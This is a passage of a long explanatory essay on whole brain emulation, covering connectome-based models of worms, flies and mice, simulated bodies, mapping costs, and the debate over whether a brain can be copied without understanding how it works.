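Suppose the time constant is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. Leaving out the brief pause that follows a real spike, we get these results:

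| Drive | Time to fire | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mV | 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 ms | 36 |
| 16 mV | 20 × ln 16 = 55.5 ms | 18 |
| 14 mV | never | 0 |

Reducing the drive by 20% halves the firing rate, and reducing it by 30% stops the neuron from firing. At 30%, the voltage levels off at 14 millivolts, below the 15 needed to fire.

Suppose the drive comes from 20 active synapses. If each contributes 1 millivolt, the neuron fires 36 times a second. If each contributes 0.8 millivolts, it fires 18 times a second, and at 0.7 it doesn't fire at all. The wiring map shows 20 synapses in every case, so a map without synaptic strengths is not enough to run a brain. An error in those strengths also spreads, because the neuron's spikes are input to hundreds of others.

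Other missing values include the delay at each synapse and the threshold of each neuron. Researchers can measure these very accurately by attaching a fine electrode to a cell, but according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, this is feasible for only about three neurons at once. Modellers therefore borrow typical values from other experiments, or adjust the values until the model reproduces recorded activity or can perform a task the animal performs.

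Recordings of neural activity also have large gaps. The most common method makes neurons glow when calcium flows into them, which happens when they fire. It can follow many cells simultaneously but usually takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to separate the spikes of a neuron that is firing quickly. Nobody has recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal at once.

### Adding a body

A brain without a body has nothing to sense and no way to act, so the last step is to connect the model to simulated eyes, muscles and surroundings. Simulated bodies have advanced faster than simulated brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, makes rapid turns in flight and flies through winding trenches without hitting the sides. But an artificial neural network controls it, which learned from recordings of real flies and by trial and error. None of the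 network's connections are copied from a fly's brain. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied the animal's nervous system.

### Progress by animal

Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the five animals they studied:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete | about half |
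| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, partly proofread | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, barely proofread | small samples, in patients |

### The worm

The millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons by the traditional count and John White and his colleagues published its wiring in 1986. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control its movement, and their virtual worm responded to a poke on the head. The group did not know the electrical properties of the neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

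Two more ambitious projects began around 2011. OpenWorm, a volunteer collaboration, set out to simulate the whole animal. David Dalrymple at MIT planned to stimulate living worms' neurons with light thousands of times and record the results. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012. OpenWorm still exists, and its simulated worm can crawl, but the *Asterisk* essay reports no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain.

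The best recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. This is an advance because the body's movements change what the brain senses next. But the model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour.

Part of the difficulty comes from the original map, which White's team pieced together from several worms. Later work found that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift from one neuron to others it doesn't touch, and no simulation of the worm yet includes them. Researchers have stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on the rest,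 covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict.

Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated, from how quickly the predictions improved with more data, that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

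Nobody has managed to emulate the worm, although its wiring has been known for forty years. Critics of emulation often cite this failure, which is strong evidence that wiring isn't enough but much weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because nobody has collected the other data an emulation would need. The worm is also harder to study than its small size suggests, because it twists and bends too quickly for software to keep track of its neurons, and most of them, unlike ours, don't fire spikes.

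### A fly model with one adjustable number

The fly provides better evidence of what wiring can do. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from a map called FlyWire. They made every neuron a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same time constant, 20 milliseconds, and threshold, 7 millivolts above rest. A connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the same constant for every connection. Whether it excited or inhibited depended on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases, which software had predicted from the microscope images.

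They adjusted only that constant, setting it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produced a plausible response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. With these settings, their equations imply that a neuron at rest will fire only if spikes reach it through about 160 synapses at once.

The main test screened 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area. The researchers activated each type in the model to see if MN9 would fire, then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies and watched the proboscis. The model predicted a response for 11 types, and 10 of them produced one. It predicted no response for the other 95, but 4 of those produced one.

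That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but most neuron types in the screen produced no response, so always guessing "no response" would have been right 92 times. A fairer summary is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did produce a response and wrongly predicted a response for only one other. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding the screen.

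Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suspected that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to slightly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results.

The model also worked for a different behaviour, cleaning the antennae, without being adjusted for it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers cleaning, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The map alone suggests that both groups can activate the cell, but in the model only the first did so strongly, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. The second group also excites three cells that seem to inhibit the same target. Removing those three cells from the model let the second group's signal through, but nobody had yet tried this in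 a fly.

To check that the wiring was responsible for these results, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in 1 run out of 100 with the shuffled ones.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Activating a neuron that inhibits its neighbours therefore has no effect in the model, because they are already silent. This probably explains why the model missed Phantom, a cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. It was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves out learning, hunger and electrical synapses. It can use wiring and a rough guess at connection strengths to predict which neurons take part in a simple reflex, but it cannot predict what a fly will do next.

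### A fly's eye trained to see motion

Missing connection strengths can also be estimated by training a model to do the circuit's job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model contains 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. By assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike, they reduced the number of unknown values to 734. They then trained the model on film clips, adjusting those values until it could detect the direction of motion in each part of the picture.

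The researchers trained the model without recordings of neural activity, so they could test it against 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the best ten versions of the model correctly predicted this preference for all 32 neuron types whose preference was known from experiments. They also correctly predicted which neurons, known as T4 and T5, respond to movement in a particular direction.

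Models with the real wiring but random parameter values still predicted neurons' light and dark preferences well, though they predicted responses to direction poorly. Wiring alone can therefore determine some of what a neuron does, but how much depends on the property being predicted.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model with identical wiring, but they did not all work the same way. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward movement in real flies. It did the same in some versions, but in others it responded to downward movement or had no preference. The versions that matched real flies were the best at detecting motion, but their average error was less than half a percent lower than that of the versions with up and down reversed. A builder without recordings from real flies could easily have picked the wrong version. But measuring this one type of neuron was enough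 to identify the versions that were also right about two of the neurons feeding into it.

The researchers then tried the same method on artificial networks for recognising handwritten digits, where they knew the correct values. When each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, a model built from the wiring and the task matched the original's activity with a correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the researchers also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every connection density. The better match in sparse networks is encouraging for attempts to copy a brain, because real brains are sparsely connected.

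### Flies that play video games

FlyWire covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which does roughly the job of our spinal cord. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because the neurons that move the proboscis are in the brain, whereas signals to the legs and wings travel outside the mapped area. A newer map covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, about 166,000 neurons in all. The full study appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map as "the largest brain map to date".

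Within days, people were posting videos of the fly's brain playing the shooting game Doom, operating a robot, trading cryptocurrency and playing Beat Saber, a game in which the player slashes at blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a complete loop from sensing to movement, and that nobody had uploaded a fly.

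The Beat Saber video's creator said the system had learned a single track and did not work on others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program to interpret the fly's neurons, or adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network played well. Mineault says this makes the connectome irrelevant, because a network with different wiring might have learned the game just as well. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test would be a good check. If a fly with scrambled connections plays equally well, the fly's actual wiring contributes nothing.

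The same test would suit more serious attempts. Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu now works, presented a fly model with a virtual body in March 2026. If such a fly walks or grooms convincingly, we need to know how much of the movement comes from the simulated brain and how much from the software that drives the legs. Shiu also owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which discloses his stake.

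### Large simulations of mouse and human brains

The best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain began before these maps existed. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, and four years later he told a conference audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team generated most of the wiring using rules based on a sample of real cells, because nobody had traced it.

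In 2013 Markram obtained about €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which was supposed to simulate the whole human brain. Many neuroscientists thought this unrealistic from the start, and hundreds of them threatened a boycott in 2014. The project ended in 2023 without the promised simulation, though it produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform. According to *Asterisk*, the project damaged brain simulation's reputation among researchers.

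Computers can now handle much larger models. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the Fudan simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, so it would have taken about ten hours to run.

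Neither model is a copy of any individual's brain. The largest piece of mouse cortex that anyone has mapped densely, synapse by synapse, is one cubic millimetre, so the builders of the mouse model had to infer the rest from statistics. The Fudan group estimated its model's wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI can't show individual cells. The group gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. These projects showed that the hardware can run a model of this size, but they can't show whether the model behaves like a brain.

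### What the maps would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Taking the images would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Schons, who at first thought the idea absurd, now expects the first mouse map to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars, provided nearly all of the proofreading can be automated. Checking a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours and, by his estimate, currently costs about $1,000, so checking all 70 million would cost about $70 billion. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces the human work about eighty-fold and processes 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would still take about 6.5 million hours.

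Schons multiplies by a thousand to estimate that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. The price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent for a human map to cost a billion dollars. The images would take up more than a zettabyte, which is the capacity of a billion one-terabyte hard drives.

His estimates for working emulations are less certain. He suggests that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, would take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He prices the human emulation below the human map it requires, which makes sense only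 if microscopes and storage become much cheaper in the meantime. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not preserve anyone's memories or personality.

### What nobody has measured

The largest gap is plasticity, the way a brain changes with experience. Learning changes the strength of synapses and how easily neurons fire, and it makes some connections grow or disappear. A model with fixed connections can react to sugar, but it can't learn that a particular smell means sugar is near. To make it learn, researchers would need to know how each kind of synapse changes after each pattern of activity.

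A connectome can't show how a brain changes over time, because the brain can only be sliced after death, so each animal yields a map of a single moment. Recordings from living animals are too short to fill the gap. In one exceptional case, a group recorded a few neurons in a fly for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, or more than 15 hours in total. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity for the zebrafish larva, even though it can learn to avoid a place where it has received electric shocks. Schons considers plasticity essential to any emulation, along with the wiring, accurate neural activity, and the influence of hormones and of cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these.

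Chemical signals are nearly as obscure. Researchers have sensors that light up in response to dopamine, serotonin and a few other substances, but the zebrafish brain alone has more than 100 neuropeptides, most of which have no sensor.

Even the fixed strengths of synapses are hard to obtain from passive recordings, because two neurons may be active together when neither affects the other. Stimulating one neuron and seeing which others respond works better. A fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about one in 10,000, or about two million pairs, has a synapse between them. Testing only those pairs assumes that neurons without synapses between them have little direct effect on each other, which the experiments on worms give some reason to doubt.

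Microscopes can follow activity in mouse and human brains only to a depth of about a millimetre, so they cannot record most of the brain. In small animals, researchers can measure both structure and activity, and they hope to learn how to predict one from the other. The most complete attempt so far uses a single zebrafish larva. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons about once a second for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then sliced and imaged the same fish's brain, and expected to finish its wiring map in 2026.

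## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Someone who reads no Japanese can photocopy a Japanese contract, and a lawyer in Tokyo will find the copy as good as the original. The machine only records which parts of the page are dark. If a brain is like the contract, researchers might reproduce one without ever learning how it thinks. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A photocopier reproduces a text without reading it.
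2. Researchers could likewise record a brain's parts, and the rules by which those parts affect one another, without knowing why they produce thought.
3. A computer that ran this record would have the original's abilities.
4. So people could build AI with human abilities without having a theory of intelligence.

The photocopier is only an illustration, and the argument depends on the claims about recording and running a brain. Nobody has yet copied even a worm's brain, but that doesn't refute those claims, because they are about what is possible. A stronger objection would be that choosing what to record requires understanding, or that nobody could tell a good copy from a bad one.

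### Moving software to a new computer

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom defended the claim about recording by separating detailed knowledge of how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from functional knowledge of why it is organised that way. They argued that researchers could have all the detailed knowledge and still not see how the parts produce intelligence. But they acknowledged that functional knowledge might help researchers decide what to measure.

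In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared copying a brain to moving software between computers. To move a program from an old computer to a new one, you could study it, guess how it works and write a new version. Or, as Hanson explains in *The Age of Em*, you could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and move the program across unchanged. An emulator for a 1980s games console can run hundreds of games that the emulator's programmer has never played.

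Hanson added that whoever moves the software must understand its programming language. For a brain, this means knowing how each kind of cell responds to signals, changes its own state and sends signals on. So on his account, copying a brain requires a great deal of understanding, but only of cells.

Tim Tyler objects in *Against Whole Brain Emulation* that people bother to write an emulator only when most of the complexity is in the software. In a brain, he thinks, much of it is in the fine structure of the cells, so the emulator would be most of the work. This isn't decisive, because a human brain has hundreds of trillions of connections shaped by a lifetime of learning, and one good emulator could run every scanned brain. His stronger objection is that a brain has no clean division between program and machine, since the synapses that store what you know also carry the signals when you use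 it. The author of a games emulator can look up what the old processor does with each instruction, but no such manual exists for a neuron.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recalls asking the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil why he talked so much about modelling the brain. As Yudkowsky tells it, Kurzweil answered that modelling the brain means we don't have to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that building AI without that understanding would always be the hardest way to do it. Kurzweil replied that people aren't willing to believe anyone can understand intelligence, and that brain modelling clearly shows them AI is possible.

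We have only Yudkowsky's account of this conversation. If he reports it fairly, Kurzweil's two answers make different claims, because imagining a copied brain could show that AI is possible even if copying one is a poor way to build it. Yudkowsky objected that Kurzweil used the idea to reassure people that AI would be benevolent. He said the scenario that the public finds easiest to accept need not be the one that happens.

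Yudkowsky also asked for one historical case in which people had reproduced a system by duplicating its smallest parts without knowing how its higher levels worked. Cloning comes close. The biologists who produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 made a genetic copy of an adult without knowing how a genome builds a sheep. But they put a nucleus from the adult into an egg cell, which already had the machinery to read the genes. The photocopied contract similarly relies on people who already know Japanese. Anyone copying a brain onto a computer also has to build the machinery that interprets the copied parts and runs them.

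### Ink, paper and braille

A photocopier works because its designers knew that the ink carries the text and the paper fibres don't. A photocopy of a braille page comes out nearly blank, because the letters are bumps and the machine records only light and dark. Someone who had never heard of braille might not realise that anything was missing.

In 2015 a blogger who writes about consciousness similarly argued that a slightly careless copy of a book or disk could closely resemble the original but contain none of its information. He added that people at least design books and disks to be readable, whereas a brain never had to be. If electrical interference changes a number in a computer's memory, engineers know that something has gone wrong, but the same kind of interference in a brain could be a fault or part of how the brain works.

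Hanson answers that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so he expects the physical properties that carry signals to be largely isolated from the others. Otherwise, irrelevant changes in the tissue would constantly disturb our thoughts. He points out that engineers were able to build working artificial ears and eyes because the signals there are easy to separate from everything else.

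In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, quotes Hanson's argument and gives examples of much less tidy signals. When a baby animal suckles, neurons in its mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that makes the milk flow. Although these neurons are unusually easy to study and researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, it took them decades to build a model in which the pulses arose from the cells' properties. The model had to include the release of oxytocin and another chemical from the neurons' dendrites, which normally receive input. These chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue without passing through synapses.

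In another of his examples, a neuron's behaviour depends on what happened hours earlier. If you eat something new and feel sick a few hours later, you may come to dislike the food, but not if you feel sick within minutes or after several days. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in one region of the cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one lasts until about three hours after it, the other until about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could find that data from these cells made no sense. Byrnes also mentions receptors that start chains of chemical reactions inside a cell, with effects on almost anything the cell does and over almost any length of time.

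Artificial ears are weak evidence against such examples, because the ear is at the edge of the nervous system and engineers know what information it is supposed to deliver. But Byrnes's examples don't show that reasoning or memory for facts depends on slow chemistry either. He admits that nobody would much mind if a copied person couldn't acquire a dislike of oysters. Yet someone who doesn't know what a chemical is for can't tell whether leaving it out will remove the copy's taste aversions or its ability to do science.

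Knowing the function can also save work. A programmer who knows what the oxytocin neurons achieve can write one line of code that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling, and leave out the dendrites.

### Does the brain have separate layers?

Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, begins with a case that seems to support the photocopier argument. In it, a friend gives you a long list of instructions, each about as simple as "decide if these two numbers are equal". You follow them all and alphabetise the titles on his boss's bookshelf, exactly as he wanted, but you may never find out that the numbers stood for books.

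Schulman accepts that a computer can work like this. Engineers build computers in layers, and each layer works without information about the layers above it, so a processor runs a web browser and a game in the same way. But he objects that nobody engineered the brain. Psychology, biology and chemistry are layers that people use to explain it, and we can't assume the brain itself divides so neatly. A complete account of what a neuron does may have to include its chemistry.

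Schulman applies this to a thought experiment by Zenon Pylyshyn, who also argued that neural networks merely implement symbols. Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons with chips, each programmed to give the same outputs as the old neuron for the same inputs. He thought it would be astonishing if the person kept talking normally but stopped meaning anything by it. Schulman replies that the story treats each neuron as a *black box*, something whose inputs and outputs are all that matter. He argues that if neurons aren't black boxes, the surgeons would be slowly killing their patient.

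Even if researchers treat neurons as black boxes, they have to infer the neurons' specification from observation. Schulman asks how accurate that specification would need to be. A processor that carries out 99.9% of its operations correctly will make a million mistakes in a billion operations, and few programs would work with that many errors.

Brains tolerate damage better than programs do, but it depends on where the damage is. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of one female fly and put the model in a virtual body. The intact fly could find all three odour sources in a small arena. After the researchers deleted a random 20% of the neurons, it still found 2.5 on average. When they deleted only the 1% with the most synapses, it found none and its legs almost stopped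 moving. A copy with an average accuracy of 99% could therefore be excellent or useless, depending on where the errors are.

Pylyshyn answered doubts about the neuron by saying that programmers could instead simulate whatever level of detail a critic named as the right one. Kurzweil similarly expected that going below the neuron might delay the project by only a decade or two. Schulman warns that the right level might be as low as elementary particles. If he is right, copying a brain could be completely impractical. But that would not refute the photocopier argument's main claim, because recording molecules doesn't require a theory of intelligence any more than recording neurons does.

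### Finding a mistake in a copy nobody understands

Suppose researchers have copied a brain, and the copy runs but behaves strangely. Byrnes asks what they would see if they opened the program. If they had copied the brain without understanding it, they would find an immense list of entries like "neuron 782384364", each with its properties and connections to other numbered neurons. If they had first worked out how the brain learns and decides, they would find something more like ordinary software, containing learning procedures, variables with names like "prediction error", and large tables of numbers holding one person's knowledge and memories.

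The second team can look for the faulty procedure. The first team has, in Byrnes's words, "a bad model and no clue how to fix it", because the fault could be a wrong number in any of the entries or a chemical that nobody thought to measure. He quotes *The Idea of the Brain* on the thirty-odd neurons that control a lobster's stomach. Researchers have known for decades how these neurons are connected, and they know what the circuit does, but they still can't fully explain how it works.

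Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly shows what such a search is like. In a living fly, an odour activates about 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which are neurons in the mushroom body, the brain region where flies learn about smells. In the simulation, any odour activated about 68% of them, and two different odours shared 90% of their most active cells. Once the cells started firing, they never stopped, even without an odour.

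The researchers traced the fault to neurons that spread excitation between the fly's smell channels. In the animal, much of this excitation travels through electrical connections, which the wiring map doesn't record. The model treated every chemical synapse these neurons make as fully excitatory, which created a self-sustaining loop. Silencing the neurons one type at a time would have been a poor way to find the problem. Silencing one of the 11 types reduced the active share of Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, and the other ten made almost no difference individually, but silencing all 11 together reduced it to 3%. Reducing the strength of one class of their synapses to 15% brought the median response to a realistic 6.8%.

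The researchers could tell that 68% was wrong only because other biologists had already studied this circuit in living flies. The wiring map alone would not have revealed the error. Earlier research also helped them with the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off. In the model, the giant fibre failed to activate the muscle's motor neuron because the model lacked the electrical connection that, along with a few chemical synapses, joins the two in a real fly. Adding the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side corrected the problem.

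This is good evidence for Byrnes's view that anyone copying a brain needs to know a lot about what its circuits do. But the clue came from measuring the Kenyon cells, which a team could have done without a theory of why a fly benefits from using so few cells for each smell.

People who favour copying can therefore reply that they can correct the model before the whole brain runs, by recording activity in living animals, comparing it with the model region by region, and adjusting the missing values until the two agree. In the model of the fly's motion-detecting circuit, measuring one type of neuron was enough to identify versions that also predicted some of its neighbours correctly.

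Recordings only partly answer Byrnes's argument. They cover only what the animal was doing at the time, so a recording made when no young were feeding would miss the oxytocin pulses. An adjusted value can also hide a missing mechanism. For example, the 104 extra synapses make the giant fibre work, but they are chemical synapses substituting for an electrical connection, and they might fail in conditions that nobody tried.

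Another reply is to measure more of the chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, which Byrnes was answering, discusses a plan by David Dalrymple, who had earlier given up on emulating the worm. One idea is to label many kinds of receptor in expanded brain tissue with combinations of fluorescent dyes, or to wash out one set of labels and add the next. According to the discussion, the most likely way for this to fail is that researchers won't be able to label enough kinds of protein.

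Byrnes doubts that copying the brain would save much work, because he thinks its cells and synapses may be just as varied as its circuits. Characterising the cells is usually assumed to be easier than understanding the circuits, on the grounds that a few kinds of cell make up a great many kinds of circuit. He estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional parts, because about 20,000 genes have to specify all of them and build the rest of the body too. The same limit applies to the kinds of cell, so the two jobs look about equally hard.

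A reply posted under Byrnes's article proposes imitating a mouse without modelling its neurons. Researchers would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors, then train an artificial network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved identically to the real one. They could later train a second network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. This might produce a very convincing virtual mouse, but the first network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, so the method would not copy a brain.

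Byrnes and the people he criticises would both start by mapping a human brain, which he thinks is the slow and expensive part.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

When Eon Systems presented its virtual fly in March 2026, it claimed to have "uploaded" a fly. The company said it combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with a model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company also used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards, to connect the parts.

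Two weeks later, Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington released a virtual fly with the brain of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. They described it in *The digital sphinx*, which the journal eLife published in August 2026 with its reviewers' comments. The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's network. A second, artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Reinforcement learning adjusted the artificial parts until the legs moved like those of real flies, while the worm's network stayed fixed.

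The sphinx walked realistically, although its brain and body came from different animals. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning happened in the artificial parts. They had not tested this, and one reviewer asked them to. Others pointed out that crawling in worms and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's network might have provided a useful rhythm.

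One of the reviewers also asked whether Brunton and colleagues could have told from the trained model if it meant anything, had they used a fly's brain and connected its senses correctly. The same question applies to Eon's fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might have walked just as well, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to check. Shiu, the company's head of engineering, agreed that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

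Minnick and colleagues avoided the sphinx's problem by not training any part of their model. One fixed rule turned odours and approaching objects into sensory signals for the network, and another turned the network's activity into body movements. They also ran the shuffling test, giving each neuron new partners while keeping its number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits. Across nine arenas, the fly with the real wiring reached 95% of the odour sources, the shuffled fly reached 18%, and a random walk at the fly's speed reached about 7%.

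This is much better evidence that the wiring matters, but the wiring did less than one might conclude from the numbers. The fixed rule already compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated a turn. The brain supplied one number for the rule to multiply by, the *valence*, which represents how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the smell. When the researchers removed the mushroom body's 4,608 neurons, the fly found none of the three sources in the small arena. When they replaced the neurons' output with a constant valence of 1.44, close to the normal value, it found all three.

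The fly's learning was even more misleading. Before training, all 20 simulated flies went to an odour. The researchers then presented the odour together with a punishment signal that weakened some of the mushroom body's synapses, and afterwards none of the flies went to it. This looked like learning to associate the smell with punishment, but the punishment signal alone also made the flies avoid the odour afterwards, because their Kenyon cells were firing all the time. After the researchers weakened the faulty synapses, only the flies that received the odour and the punishment signal together learned to avoid the odour.

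A test of a copied brain therefore has to include cases where a good copy and a bad one would behave differently. To choose those cases, the test's designers need some idea of how the brain might produce the behaviour.

### What would count as a true copy?

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* sets a stricter standard than any test of behaviour. It begins with a simple model of a forest fire, a grid in which each square is an unburned tree, a burning tree or empty ground. A burning tree sets its neighbours alight and then disappears. We can reproduce this model in several ways:

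| System | Same pattern of change? | Real burning objects? | Fire spreads by heat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | yes | no | no |
| Candles on a chessboard, which students light according to the rules | yes | yes | no |
| Matches standing close together on a chessboard | yes | yes | yes |

All three systems simulate the forest fire, but only the matches *duplicate* it. A duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties as the original and changes through the same relevant causes. Duplication is more demanding than emulation, because a program can emulate a neuron by calculating its voltages, whereas a duplicate must have those voltages.

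The paper applies this to a 2008 model of part of the mammalian brain with a million neurons, and concludes that a duplicate of a brain would need:

1. huge numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses
2. neuron-like parts that produce spikes
3. activity that depends on the movement of ions
4. synapse-like parts that respond to dopamine and enzymes
5. synapses that change over both short and long periods
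6. the right connections between all of these parts

Different devices already meet most of these conditions separately. A silicon circuit from 1991 spikes much like a neuron in the cortex, and a more recent artificial synapse changes in response to dopamine from living cells. But no program can meet all the conditions, however accurate, so every simulated fly and emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would fail.

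That verdict matters if we think a mind depends on the brain's physical processes. It matters much less for the photocopier argument, whose conclusion is only that the copy would have the original's abilities, because a program can add, play chess or plan a journey without moving any ions.

The paper's account of relevance is more awkward for the argument. On this account, every duplicate is a duplicate relative to some model of the original, because an object that shared all the original's causal powers would be an exact copy, including every memory. A metal heart duplicates a human heart if we care about pumping blood, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its anatomy but can't pump. Doctors can choose between them because they know what a heart is for and how much error a patient can survive. People copying a brain for its intelligence would have to choose which properties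 to keep, and how accurately, without an equally good model of intelligence.

The copiers could still succeed by trial and error, or by recording far more than they need, so the photocopier argument is right that a copy doesn't logically require a theory of intelligence. But it wrongly implies that they could do without any understanding. They would have to understand cells, know what a great many circuits do in living animals, and have good enough hypotheses to design tests that a bad copy would fail.

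### Controlling a copy

Schulman thinks that if people did create AI without understanding intelligence, they would have "no idea how to control it". They couldn't improve it or extract one ability and leave the rest.

Byrnes would welcome some of these limits. He imagines a file that runs a copy of one very clever and kind person and mostly breaks if anyone changes it. Its owners could run many copies at high speed and ask them to work out how to make advanced AI safe. If the owners understood the copy, they or their rivals could alter it, perhaps by giving it ten times as much cortex and replacing its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. Byrnes wishes he could believe that someone will make such a file without understanding it, but he expects anyone who gets a copied person to work will have learned enough to change one.

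Both may overestimate how much protection or helplessness comes from not understanding the brain. Someone who can run a copy can also make a thousand slightly different versions and keep the one that does best on a test. Breeders changed dogs in much the same way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

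## What a working copy would explain

Suppose researchers copy the brain of a Chinese woman who is afraid of dogs, and the copy works. It remembers her school, talks to her friends in Mandarin and backs away from a simulated dog.

Its builders can predict how she would react to a particular dog by showing that dog to the copy. They can also predict what a change would do by making it in the copy and running the copy again. But they may have no idea why she is afraid, or how to cure her fear without harming the rest of her mind. They may also be unable to tell whether the copy feels any fear, or understands the Mandarin it speaks.

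*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* describes reproducing a system's responses as perhaps the simplest kind of reverse engineering. The 2021 paper also cites the observation that researchers can fully simulate an artificial neural network without understanding it. Each run of the copied brain shows how it responds to one situation. To find out whether the woman fears all dogs or only those that bark, the builders would have to test the copy with many dogs, much as a psychologist would test the woman herself.

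### A chip with every transistor visible

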